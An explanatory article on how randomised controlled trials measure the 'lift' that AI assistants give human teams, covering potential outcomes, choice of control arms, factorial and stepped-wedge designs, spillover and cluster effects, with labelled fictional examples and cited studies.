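# Controlled tests of how much AI assistants improve the performance of human teams

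## What is a controlled test of AI assistance, and what does "lift" mean?

A controlled test of AI assistance is an experiment that measures how much an AI assistant changes the performance of the people who work with it. The experimenter recruits comparable people or teams, randomly gives some of them the assistant, has the others do the same task without it, and compares the results. Each group is an *arm* of the experiment. The arm without the assistant is the control group, and the teams in it are *human-only teams*. A *hybrid team* is one or more people working with the AI. The *lift* is the difference in performance that the assistant causes, which can be positive, zero, or negative.

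A controlled test differs from a benchmark, the usual way of grading AI models. A benchmark scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, and no users take part. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a high benchmark score does not imply that the model's users will do better at real tasks. They may ask it the wrong thing, ignore a good answer or trust a bad one.

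An example will help. Imagine a company with 100 customer-support teams of eight people each, which judges a team by the number of cases it closes per day. The company is considering an AI assistant that drafts replies and looks up past cases, and it wants to know what the assistant would add. (The company and all its figures are fictional.)

### Two possible results, one of them invisible

Over a particular four weeks, a team will close Y(1) cases per day if it has the assistant and Y(0) if it doesn't. Statisticians call these two numbers *potential outcomes*, an idea that Jerzy Neyman proposed in 1923 and Donald Rubin later extended beyond experiments. The team's lift is Y(1) − Y(0).

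The company can see only one of the two results for each team, because a team that had the assistant in those four weeks did not also spend them without it. A team's *counterfactual* is what it would have achieved under the other condition, and it cannot be measured. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

Holland shows that measuring the same team twice, first without the assistant and then with it, works only under two assumptions. The result without the assistant must not depend on when the company measures it, and the first round of work must not change the team in a way that affects the second. Both assumptions are plausible for a light switch, Holland's own example, but much less plausible for a support team. Staff leave, the product develops a new bug, and customers complain more in December than in March. A before-and-after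 comparison counts the effects of all these changes as part of the assistant's effect.

The alternative is to give up on knowing the lift for any single team and to aim for the average over all of them:

average lift = mean of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = mean of Y(1) − mean of Y(0)

The whole method depends on the step from the middle expression to the last one, which is simple arithmetic. Calculating the middle expression requires both numbers for every team, but the last requires only two averages, which the company can estimate from *different* teams.

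### Why random assignment works

Which teams, though? Suppose that an all-knowing observer could write down both potential outcomes for four of the company's teams.

| Team | Without AI, Y(0) | With AI, Y(1) | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 120 | +12 |
| B | 133 | 131 | −2 |
| C | 116 | 126 | +10 |
| D | 123 | 127 | +4 |
| Average | 120 | 126 | +6 |

The true average lift is 6 cases per day. Suppose the company lets teams volunteer, and the two strongest, B and D, take the assistant. They average 129 cases with it, while A and C average 112 without it. The assistant appears to add 17 cases, nearly three times the true lift, because B and D were already stronger than A and C. This error is called *selection bias*.

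If the company draws lots instead, there are six equally likely ways to choose two teams out of four. The six possible differences between the arms are −5, −1, 6, 6, 13 and 17, and their average is exactly 6. Any one draw can still give a wrong answer, even the volunteers' misleading 17, but the lottery removes the systematic bias. In Holland's terms, random assignment makes it plausible that who gets the assistant is independent of the potential outcomes, and then the control group's average is a fair estimate of what the hybrid teams would have done without the AI. The remaining error is due to chance and shrinks as the number of teams grows, from far too large with four teams to tolerable with 100.

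The average also doesn't show that Team B closes fewer cases with the assistant. Holland warns that when effects vary a lot between units, the average may be irrelevant to a particular unit, however carefully one estimates it.

Software companies call this design an *A/B test*. A program randomly assigns each user to version A or version B of a web page, and the company compares what the two groups do. When A is the existing page and B is the new one, the test follows the same logic as the one with the support teams.

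### Reading the result

Suppose the company runs the trial on all 100 teams, 50 hybrid and 50 human-only. Over four weeks, the hybrid teams average 126 cases per day and the human-only teams average 120. The estimated lift is 6 cases per day, or 5%. The company then has to decide how much to trust that estimate.

That depends first on how much teams differ anyway. The *standard deviation* (SD) is roughly the typical distance between one team's result and the average of its arm (strictly, the square root of the average squared distance). If the SD is 15 cases and the results follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of the human-only teams close between 105 and 135 cases per day. Dividing the lift by the SD gives 6/15 = 0.4 SD. Researchers like this unit because it lets them roughly compare a trial that counts cases with one that grades essays.

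A second lottery would have put different teams in each arm and produced a somewhat different estimate. The *standard error* estimates how much the result would typically vary from draw to draw. Here it is √(15²/50 + 15²/50) = 3 cases. A 95% *confidence interval* extends about two standard errors to each side of the estimate, so it runs from just above 0 to about 12 cases. The 95% means that if the company repeated the trial many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true average lift.

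The *p-value* is the probability that luck alone would produce a gap of at least 6 cases, in either direction, if the assistant made no difference. In this trial it is about 0.048. People often misread it as the probability that the assistant makes no difference.

By convention, a result is "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05, and the company's result is just under that threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, on the grounds that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. It also recommends that researchers describe evidence as "suggestive" or "strong" instead of classifying it as significant or non-significant. The interval is probably more useful to a manager than either threshold. Twelve extra cases per team per day might well pay for the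 licences and half a case might not, but this trial's results are compatible with either.

The same guidelines include a template for stating a result that requires the writer to specify the comparison. For the company, the result would read roughly: "Among these support teams, assignment to the assistant caused an estimated change of 6 cases closed per team per day (95% confidence interval 0 to 12), compared with teams on the existing software, over four weeks. Any wider claim needs more evidence."

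A trial can lead to a wrong conclusion even when the arithmetic is correct. Researchers group the main ways this happens under three kinds of validity. *Construct validity* is how well the trial's measures and conditions match what the company wants to know. It suffers if a team can raise its count by closing cases it has not solved. *Internal validity* is the extent to which the assistant, rather than some other difference between the arms, produced the gap. *External validity* is the extent to which the result would hold for other people, tasks, periods and AI models.

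All three are harder to secure in a trial of AI than in a trial of a drug, where researchers can usually assume that the last patient gets the same substance as the first. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running randomised controlled trials (RCTs) of this sort. The interviewees described models that change during a study and users whose skill with AI keeps shifting.

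### From farm plots to web pages

*Field Experiments in Economics*, a survey by Steven Levitt and John List, traces the statistical method behind these tests to the work of Neyman and Ronald Fisher on agricultural plots in the 1920s and 1930s. Some soil is better for reasons nobody can fully see, so choosing at random which plots get the fertiliser stops the good soil from systematically favouring one treatment.

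Medical researchers refined random assignment by concealing the assignments in advance. The trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis that Britain's Medical Research Council published in 1948 is reputed to be the first properly conducted randomised clinical trial. Its planners used random numbers to decide who would get the drug. *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* recounts that they kept the assignments in sealed envelopes. The secrecy mattered because a doctor who knows what the next patient will receive may enrol a healthier or sicker one, even without ill intent. A support manager who knows which team will get the AI assistant next could bias a test in the same way.

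In the mid-twentieth century, governments began running large social experiments on groups of people, using a method previously applied to plots of land. The method became popular in economics only in the 2000s, according to UChicago News' *Field experiments, explained*.

Technology companies then made controlled experiments easy to run in large numbers. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft each run more than 20,000 a year. About two-thirds of the promising ideas that these companies built and tested failed to improve the metric they were meant to improve, and in well-optimised products such as search engines the failure rate was 80–90%. These results are a reason to be less sure that a new tool will help. The companies can also look for smaller effects than an employer can, because their experiments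 commonly reach over a million users each. They can look for a 0.5% change in revenue, while the support company, with 100 teams, can barely detect an effect of 5%.

### Who relies on these tests, and what they call them

Researchers have run such trials on customer service, legal work and software development, and employers would look for this kind of evidence. AI developers and regulators are also interested because an assistant that improves a team's work might also help someone planning harm. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, seven examined worst-case misuse to some degree, and biology was the most common subject. Fifteen of the 16 were randomised trials with at least two arms, and the median number of participants was 110.

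People in the AI field usually call such a test a "human uplift study". The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (July 2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), lists these studies among the methods developers can use to evaluate models for systemic risks. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that developers who sign it can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by adhering to it. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven leading developers and credited only Anthropic with a controlled trial. That trial gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had a version of the Claude model without its safeguards.

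The meaning of "uplift" is not fully settled, even though the word appears in official documents. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* compares several usages. The research organisation RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) uses it for help to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which does not involve human performance.

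A single document can use "uplift" in more than one sense. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the technical report it published with that model in September 2026, lists "uplift trials" among the evidence for its risk decisions. It also reports "uplift" scores from 0 to 4 that expert reviewers gave to scenarios they had developed with the model. The biologists' median score was 2. These scores are experts' judgements of how useful the help was. They may be good judgements, but they were made without a control group, so they do not measure lift in the sense of Y(1) − Y(0).

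*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says that uplift "is not well defined" and is therefore hard to measure. It recommends recording success at several points in a laboratory procedure, and how people used the AI, instead of relying on a single yes-or-no test of whether uplift occurred.

Lift, defined as the mean of Y(1) − Y(0), can be positive or negative. The term "uplift" implies a gain, and Paskov and colleagues call it a "misnomer" for that reason, citing the 2025 trial in which Becker and colleagues found that experienced software developers worked more slowly with the AI tools of the time. Statisticians call the same quantity the "average treatment effect", which doesn't imply a direction.

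## Which groups should the test compare?

The support company's trial compared eight-person teams that had the assistant with eight-person teams that didn't. That comparison suits a manager who is deciding whether to buy the tool and doesn't plan to change the teams. A manager who wants to leave a vacancy unfilled, or to give one person and an AI the work that two people do now, needs a different comparison.

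| Decision | One arm | Other arm |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to buy the assistant | Existing team with AI | Existing team without AI |
| Whether to fill a vacancy with AI | Two people and an AI | Three people |
| Whether one person can do a pair's work | One person with AI | Two people without AI |
| Whether to keep people on the task | Team with AI | AI alone |
| How to work with the AI | Team using AI in one way | Team using AI in another way |

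Researchers have studied these decisions unevenly. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), a review of experiments, counted 34 papers on one person working with one AI, but only seven on two people with one AI and six on more than three people with one AI.

### Adding an AI, replacing a person, or using the AI alone

Suppose the company asks some of its staff to write plans for reducing repeat complaints, and graders who don't know which plans involved AI score them out of 100. (These scores are fictional too.) Pairs average 58 without AI and 64 with it, and groups of three without AI average 62. Adding AI to a pair therefore raises the average by 6 points, while adding a third person raises it by 4, so replacing the third person with AI raises it by 2. A trial that includes only the groups of three and the pairs with AI can measure that 2-point difference, but it also needs pairs without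 AI to measure how much the AI and the third person each add.

In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of replacing human group members with AIs, using 905 people recruited in August and September 2025. Every discussion group had three members: three humans, two humans and an AI, or one human and two AIs. The researchers didn't tell participants that some members might be AIs, and they programmed each AI to be either supportive or contrarian. In ten-minute text chats, supportive AIs improved the quality of discussion and contrarian ones reduced it. The effect of replacing a person therefore depended on how the researchers had programmed the AI, so "an AI teammate" is too vague a description of an experimental arm.

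An AI-only arm shows whether the people still add anything. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, define two contrasts. If T is the result of people working with AI, Y_H the result of the people alone and Y_A the result of the AI alone, then

Δ_H = mean of (T − Y_H)

Δ_A = mean of (T − Y_A)

Δ_H is the lift. Khosravi and Huo recommend keeping the joint arrangement only if both Δ_H and Δ_A exceed the organisation's minimum, which may be zero. A positive lift with a negative Δ_A would mean that the assistant helps the staff while the staff make the assistant's results worse.

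The AI-only arm needs to be specified as carefully as the others, because people still have to write the instructions and may have to check the result. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a pipeline that drafted research without human intervention, and points out that such a system only postpones human verification. If a support manager spends an hour checking each AI-written plan, that hour is part of the time the AI-only arm takes.

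### Individuals and teams, with and without AI

Several of these decisions can share one trial. In a *2 by 2 factorial design*, the experimenter varies two things at once, here whether people work alone or in a team and whether they have AI. That makes four arms. A field experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, used this layout. For the complaint plans, the results might be:

| | Without AI | With AI | Lift |
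|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Two people | 58 | 64 | +6 |
| Gain from the second person | +8 | +2 | |

The *interaction* is the difference between the two lifts:

interaction = (team with AI − team without AI) − (individual with AI − individual without AI)

= (64 − 58) − (62 − 50) = −6

The AI adds 6 points less to a pair than to an individual. The bottom row gives the same −6, since a second person adds 8 points without AI and only 2 with it. A plausible reason for a negative interaction is that the AI and the colleague contribute much the same things, such as ideas or a second look at a draft. An interaction of zero would mean that their contributions add up, and a positive one would mean that teams gain more from the AI than individuals do.

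In this example, one person with AI (62) also beats two people without it (58). The pair with AI still scores highest, but the company would be paying a second salary for 2 more points.

The interaction, which is the difference between AI's effect on pairs and its effect on individuals, depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose AI raised individuals' scores from 40 to 50 and pairs' scores from 60 to 72. Pairs would gain more points (12 against 10) but a smaller percentage (20% against 25%), so the sign of the interaction would depend on whether the test measured gains in points or percentages. A test that is too easy also distorts the interaction. If pairs already score near the maximum without AI, they have little room to improve, and AI will appear to help individuals more.

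Interactions are also hard to estimate precisely. In a trial of 100 plans, with 25 in each arm and a standard deviation of 15 points in every arm, the average lift across individuals and pairs compares 50 plans with 50 others and has a standard error of 3 points. The interaction combines four averages of only 25 plans each, so its standard error is √(4 × 15²/25) = 6 points. The 95% confidence interval around −6 would run from about −18 to +6. Halving a standard error takes four times as many plans, which is why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says that testing an interaction needs roughly four times the sample of a main effect. That assumes the interaction is as large as the main effect, and a smaller interaction would need an even larger trial.

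Leaving out one of the four arms makes the interaction impossible to calculate. In *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams*, Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong (2024) randomly assigned 122 teams of three to five people to work with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point scale of overall quality, human-only teams averaged 5.6 and hybrid teams about 6.0. In a second experiment, 139 individuals did the same tasks with GPT-4 and averaged 5.2. Nobody worked alone without AI, so the fourth arm is missing. Li and colleagues note that the AI had a much smaller effect on their teams than earlier studies had found for individuals, but those studies used different tasks and participants.

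Li and colleagues' comparison of individuals with teams has a second weakness: they didn't randomly assign who worked alone. The individuals also finished much sooner. After adjusting for working time, they found no significant difference between individuals with AI and human-only teams, and concluded that the two performed comparably. But working alone affects how long people take, so the adjustment can't show what would have happened if everyone had been given the same time.

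A non-significant difference doesn't establish that two arms perform equally well. If the company wants to know whether one person with AI can replace a pair, it should run a *non-inferiority test*. It decides beforehand how large a loss it would accept, say 3 points, and concludes that the person with AI is good enough only if the whole confidence interval for the difference (person with AI minus pair) lies above −3.

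### What has to be equal across the arms

The groups should differ only in what the company wants to test. Everyone should get the same task, time limit, incentives, information and training. Small differences are easy to introduce by accident. For instance, if only the hybrid teams have to create an account and learn a new screen, they lose time that the human-only teams spend working.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang dealt with this problem in early 2023 by using a placebo. They gave 453 professionals two writing tasks. Between the tasks, half of them signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The others signed up for Overleaf, a document editor of little use for the task, so that both groups had the trouble of signing up for a tool. The groups weren't fully matched, because the ChatGPT group also received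 guidance on using its tool.

A time limit changes what a trial measures. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, most participants could stop when they liked, and those with ChatGPT took 11 minutes less than the control group's 27 and earned higher grades. A fifth of the participants had to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task, so AI could affect only the quality of their work. Their estimated gain in grades was 0.33 SD, but the group was too small for this to be statistically significant. A company that cares about both speed and quality would miss any gain in speed if its trial fixed the time.

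Incentives can differ between arms even when the rules are the same. Li and colleagues promised a gift worth about $50 to the top 20% of teams. If hybrid and human-only teams compete for one such prize, the human-only teams may conclude they can't win and stop trying. They may also resent not having the AI. Li and colleagues guarded against that resentment by letting human-only teams refine their work with ChatGPT after submitting the version that counted. Noy and Zhang tested whether the pay scheme affected their result by randomly assigning participants in both arms to different bonus rules. The results were nearly identical under a flat rate per grade point and under a scheme with an extra reward for top grades.

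Participants' beliefs about their teammates can also affect performance. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) found that teams navigating through rings did worse when one member was presented as an AI, even though a human expert was secretly controlling it. Yan and colleagues avoided this problem by telling no one about the AIs, but an employer can hardly do that with an assistant its staff have to use. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that hiding the AI is often infeasible, so results partly reflect what users expect of it. The company can at least give both arms equally neutral instructions and avoid describing the AI to one of them as an exciting new tool.

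### Is it the AI or the training?

Training is probably the most common addition to an AI arm. If hybrid teams get the assistant and a workshop while human-only teams get neither, the difference between them is the effect of AI plus training. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) randomly assigned 164 law students to take an exam without AI, with optional AI, or with optional AI after about ten minutes of training. AI access without training did not improve performance. Students with training scored 0.27 grade points higher than those with untrained access, about a third of a letter grade. A trial comparing only the no-AI and trained groups could not have shown that access alone did not help, so crediting the AI alone for any difference would have been misleading.

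It is less clear why the training helped. It raised the share of students who used the AI from 26% to 41%, and Chen and Bao's estimates suggest that it helped mainly through this increase, though the confidence intervals are wide. If the increase in use explained the whole gain, the additional 15% of students would each have had to gain about 1.8 grade points (0.27/0.15), or roughly two letter grades. That is a lot to expect from a chatbot in one exam, so part of the gain may be due to chance or to the training session itself.

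The company could give human-only teams a placebo workshop of the same length, with the same trainer, on how to search its existing case records. Both arms would then get the attention, the encouragement and the break from routine. The remaining difference between them would still combine the effect of the assistant with the effect of instruction in using it. To separate those two effects, the company would need another arm that gets the assistant without the instruction.

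Another solution is to train everybody. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, had law students do legal tasks with or without GPT-4. According to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*, the 60 students learned to use GPT-4 first. This design measures how much GPT-4 helps trained users, which is what a firm that plans to train all its staff would want to know. It doesn't show how untrained staff would do.

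Training does not always help. In a trial reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Franco and colleagues had 572 students learn some Esperanto with web browsing only, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT and brief written guidance. On a later exam without AI, neither ChatGPT group differed detectably from the browsing group. That exam measured what students had learned, whereas Chen and Bao measured how well participants performed while using the AI.

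Bundling several changes into one arm also causes trouble in trials that compare ways of using an AI. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Farach, Cambon and colleagues, all at Microsoft, studied 194 pairs of employees at the retailer Gap Inc., all of whom had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. One arm used Copilot freely on a joint task, then had standard training before an individual task. The other had to discuss the joint task on a call and let Copilot draft from the transcript, then had training that presented AI as a "thought partner". The second arm scored 10.7 out of 22 on the joint task, compared with 15.6 for the first. Only 71 of its 97 pairs produced a document, compared with 93 of 97 in the first arm.

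The first arm worked in the morning and the second in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues calculate that tiredness could explain the gap only if its effect were about three times the largest documented, so the protocol probably did harm, though the two sessions may have differed in other ways. The individual task is harder to interpret because the employees who got the new training had just been through the frustrating protocol, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two. A trial with four arms, one for each combination of protocol and training, could have separated them if every arm had been run in both sessions.

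### What may the control group use?

"Without AI" is an incomplete description of a control group, because people without the assistant still use other tools. Suppose the support company's assistant adds 14 cases per team per day compared with a bare case list, 6 compared with software that has search and suggested replies, and 2 compared with last year's AI assistant. All three figures can be correct, but the company should use the one measured against the tools its teams will have if it doesn't buy the assistant.

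Paskov and colleagues found that control conditions varied widely. Some trials limited controls to basic internet search, while others gave them human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, so an estimate of Copilot's effect is "always relative to something". In *Dear Diary* (2024), a workplace trial of Copilot, researchers told the control group not to use generative AI coding tools for three weeks. Such a trial can inform a firm that has no AI tools, but a firm that wants to switch from one coding assistant to another needs a trial in which the controls keep the old one.

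*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists four possible controls (no tool, a placebo interface, an alternative tool, or standard practice) and recommends that researchers justify their choice. The placebo interface has the same layout as the AI version but with the AI features switched off, so that the effect of a better interface isn't attributed to the AI. It is the right control for isolating the AI's effect. A buyer who can only get the new interface and the AI together might reasonably prefer standard practice as the control, provided the result is attributed to the whole product.

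### How does the team get the AI?

A team of eight can receive different treatments: one shared assistant, eight private ones, or an agent that edits the team's documents itself. Li and colleagues compared the first two and found almost no difference in average quality (5.99 with one shared ChatGPT and 5.97 with one per member). But teams with several assistants produced more very good and very bad work. Among these teams, those in which a few members wrote most of the prompts tended to do better. The researchers didn't assign anyone to write the prompts, though, so those teams may simply have had a skilled user.

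Private assistants might also divide a team. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* suggests that one-to-one sessions can create "silos", in which each member builds a separate context that colleagues can't see. It proposes AI that connects members' work and exposes their disagreements, as a hypothesis for future trials. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, found some support for the concern about coordination in 1,482 sessions with simulated teams. Adding collaborators could lower performance when nothing structured their work, while a shared memory combined with approval steps improved performance. The human members were simulated too, so the result still needs to be tested in a trial with people.

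When AI agents can act on shared work, researchers also have to decide, for example, whether an agent can overwrite a colleague's text and who has to approve the change. *Pairit* (2026) presents a platform on which researchers can write these rules, the make-up of each team and its communication channels into a single configuration file, which other laboratories can use to run the same experiment. A company can do much the same on paper by recording, for each arm, how many assistants a team has, who can see the conversations, and what the AI may change without asking.

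## How should teams be assigned, and how many are needed?

The support company drew lots among its teams, but it could have drawn them among customer cases, employees, offices or days instead. Whatever the lottery assigns is called the *unit of randomisation*. Smaller units are more numerous, which makes the estimate more precise. But they are also closer together, so giving the AI to one can change the results of another that is supposed to do without it. Researchers call this a *spillover*.

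Suppose the company's 100 teams work in 20 offices, five teams in each, and the trial lasts 20 working days. At 120 cases per team per day, the teams would handle about 240,000 cases.

| Unit | Number available | Advantage | How one arm can affect the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task (one case) | 240,000 | Compares each person with themselves | People take ideas and spare time from one case to the next |
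| Person | 800 | Many units | Teammates share prompts and work jointly |
| Team | 100 | The whole team works with the AI, as it would after a purchase | Neighbouring teams copy each other |
| Site (one office) | 20 | Keeps most sharing inside one arm | Offices share work or a chat channel |
| Time period (one day, with AI on or off for everyone) | 20 | No team works beside a team in the other arm | What people learn on AI days helps them on other days |

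Trials with software developers have often assigned single tasks to be done with or without AI. This works only if having AI for one task doesn't change how the person does the others. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which it did. In August 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to work with or without an AI agent. The agent handled some standard chats under the workers' supervision, and the workers handled all other chats themselves. Those other chats became 1.8% shorter, and customers rated them 0.09 points higher on a five-point scale, apparently because the workers had more attention to spare. Alibaba could measure this gain because it had assigned workers rather than chats. If it had assigned chats, the ones without AI would have been the control group, and their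 improvement would have distorted the comparison.

Assigning individuals is reasonable when people work alone, as Alibaba's remote gig workers did. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports an earlier trial in which the company assigned 5,940 new service agents individually for four weeks in early 2024.

Assigning AI access to individual workers may not show an employer what would happen if the whole team had it. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 firms between September 2023 and October 2024, about half of whom received Microsoft 365 Copilot. Access to Copilot cut the time workers spent on email by 1.3 hours a week but had no detectable effect on time in meetings. Copilot may do little for meetings, or meetings may change only when most participants have it. The trial can't distinguish these explanations, because the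 median worker had only one close colleague with access. Even in the half of the sample with the most such colleagues, an average of only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had it. Dillon and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been unable to detect effects on teams.

### How spillover distorts the lift

Suppose every team would close 120 cases a day without AI, and the assistant raises that to 125 for the hybrid teams. The human-only teams in the same offices copy some of the hybrid teams' prompts and answers, and close 122. The trial would measure a gain of 3 cases a day, although the company would gain 5 per team by giving everyone the assistant. A larger trial would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 5.

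Spillover can also exaggerate the lift. If all teams draw from one queue with a fixed number of cases, each hybrid team may close 6 more cases than before and leave 6 fewer for each human-only team. The trial would then show a lift of 12 cases per team, even though the company closed no more cases than before.

Paskov and colleagues distinguish spillover, in which the AI's influence reaches the control group indirectly, from contamination, in which control participants use AI themselves. The specialists they interviewed suggested keeping the AI and control groups apart by staggering their schedules or recruiting from dispersed places.

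Assigning whole offices puts every team in an office in the same arm. Copying between neighbours then no longer mixes the arms, and the measured lift in the first example returns to 5. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) explains that this works when units have close ties within each group and few ties between groups. A company-wide channel for sharing good prompts would break this condition, and offices that share one queue would still compete for cases.

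The company could also measure spillover directly by drawing lots twice, first to choose which offices get any AI and then to choose which teams in those offices get it. In the example, hybrid teams would close 125 cases, human-only teams in the same offices would close 122, and teams in offices with no AI would close 120. The full lift is 125 − 120 = 5 cases, and the spillover is 122 − 120 = 2 cases.

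Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, used this design in a Chinese hospital, with over 10,000 outpatient visits. They randomly divided the doctors into two groups, then gave half of one group's patients access to a medical chatbot before their appointments. Patients without the chatbot received similar care in both groups, so there was no sign that it had changed how doctors treated patients who didn't have it. But only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it, so fewer than one in ten of the patients seen by doctors in that group had consulted it. A support team whose neighbours use an assistant all day is much more exposed to its effects than these doctors were.

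### Balancing the arms

A lottery can still put most of the strong teams in one arm by chance. *Stratified assignment* makes this less likely. The company sorts its teams into groups, or *strata*, by something that predicts performance, such as last quarter's cases, and then runs a separate lottery within each group.

The four teams from the first section show the benefit of stratifying. Choosing two of them at random gave six possible estimates of the lift, from −5 to 17. The company could instead put the strong teams, B and D, in one stratum and the weak ones, A and C, in another, then draw one team from each to get the assistant. That leaves four possible draws, with estimates of −1, 6, 6 and 13. The average is still 6, but the two worst draws, which put both strong teams in the same arm, can't happen.

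*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stratifying by expertise and by skill with AI, and measuring both before random assignment. A large sample allows many strata. The trial in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), which gave researchers AI feedback on their papers, stratified more than 30,000 manuscripts by 150 fields. A trial with 100 teams can probably stratify by only two or three characteristics, because with more, many strata would contain a single team.

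Stratification balances the arms of an experiment only on the variables used to stratify. Farach and colleagues stratified the pairs at Gap by department and also balanced the arms on job level and comfort with AI, but they ran one arm in the morning and the other in the afternoon, and neither step could correct for that difference.

### Designs in which every team gets the AI

In a *crossover* trial, each team works under both conditions in random order. Half of the support teams would have the assistant in the first month and the other half in the second. This adds a month to the trial, but it lets the company compare each team with itself, so permanent differences between teams cancel out. If a team's results in the two months have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error falls from 3 cases to 15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.7)/100), or about 1.2.

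The main weakness of testing each team both with and without the assistant is *carry-over*, when the first condition still affects results in the second. Suppose the assistant adds 6 cases a day, and teams that lose it after the first month keep 2 of them because they saved its best answers. The difference between the two months is then only 4 for those teams, but 6 for teams that get the assistant second. The trial's estimate is the average, 5, which is too low. If people instead got out of practice while using the assistant, they would do worse after losing it, and the estimate would be too high. Drug trials often leave a gap between the two periods for the first drug to leave the body. A gap is less useful here, because teams can still use the answers they saved after it ends.

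Carry-over from AI use can appear within an hour. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 148 three-person student teams to different schedules of access to DeepSeek V3.2 during a 40-minute product-design task. In the stage for selecting and developing ideas, 29% of queries from teams that had just received the assistant were requests for new ideas, compared with 11% from teams that had already used it for brainstorming. Both groups had the same assistant with the same instructions. Chen and colleagues found suggestive evidence of a much longer effect. In the months after their chatbot trial, patients who had been offered the chatbot were still slightly more likely to have diagnostic tests.

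A *stepped-wedge* trial avoids taking the AI away. Every team starts without it and gets it at a randomly chosen date. The support company might divide its teams into four groups of 25:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | No AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Group 2 | No AI | No AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Group 3 | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI | AI |
| Group 4 | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI |

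The company has to compare teams within the same month, because the "AI" cells fall two months later on average than the "No AI" cells. If every team's output were rising by 3 cases a month for some other reason, comparing all the "AI" cells with all the "No AI" cells would make an assistant that had no effect appear to add 6 cases.

This design suits organisations that can't introduce a tool everywhere at once. UW Health, a Wisconsin hospital system, chose it for that reason when testing software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarises a 24-week stepped-wedge trial of the same product, Abridge. The 66 practitioners who took part spent 0.36 fewer hours a day on documentation with the software.

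A stepped-wedge trial takes longer than a simple two-arm comparison, so teams have more time to copy from one another. It also mixes teams that have just received the AI with teams that have used it for months. If the AI's benefit grows with practice, a single average across all these teams can be misleading.

### Why 800 people can count as 333

The company's main outcome, cases closed per team, gives one number for each team. The company might also score individuals, for example by customer ratings, which would give it 800 scores. But those scores are not independent evidence, because teammates share a manager, a product and a set of customers, so their scores tend to be alike whether or not they have the AI.

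The *intracluster correlation coefficient* (ICC) measures how alike they are. It is the share of the total variation in individual scores that comes from differences between teams. An ICC of 0 means that teammates are no more alike than strangers, and an ICC of 1 means that all members of a team have the same score. The *design effect* is the factor by which this similarity increases the number of people needed:

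design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of people in each team. With eight people per team and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4. The 800 people therefore carry as much information as 800/2.4, or about 333, people assigned individually.

An analyst who ignored this and treated the 800 people as independent would calculate a standard error too small by a factor of √2.4, or about 1.5. If the assistant made no difference, the trial would then have about a 21% chance of a false positive instead of 5%.

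An ICC of 0.2 is a cautious assumption. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most ICCs between 0 and 0.20, and *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching programmes and clinical sites. The planners of a workplace trial described in *Working conditions of healthcare workers and clients' satisfaction with care* assumed 0.037, based on a study of Italian public servants. They calculated a design effect of 1.33, so that their 500 participants would count as 375. (The protocol gives the average group as five people, but 1.33 is the result for groups of ten.)

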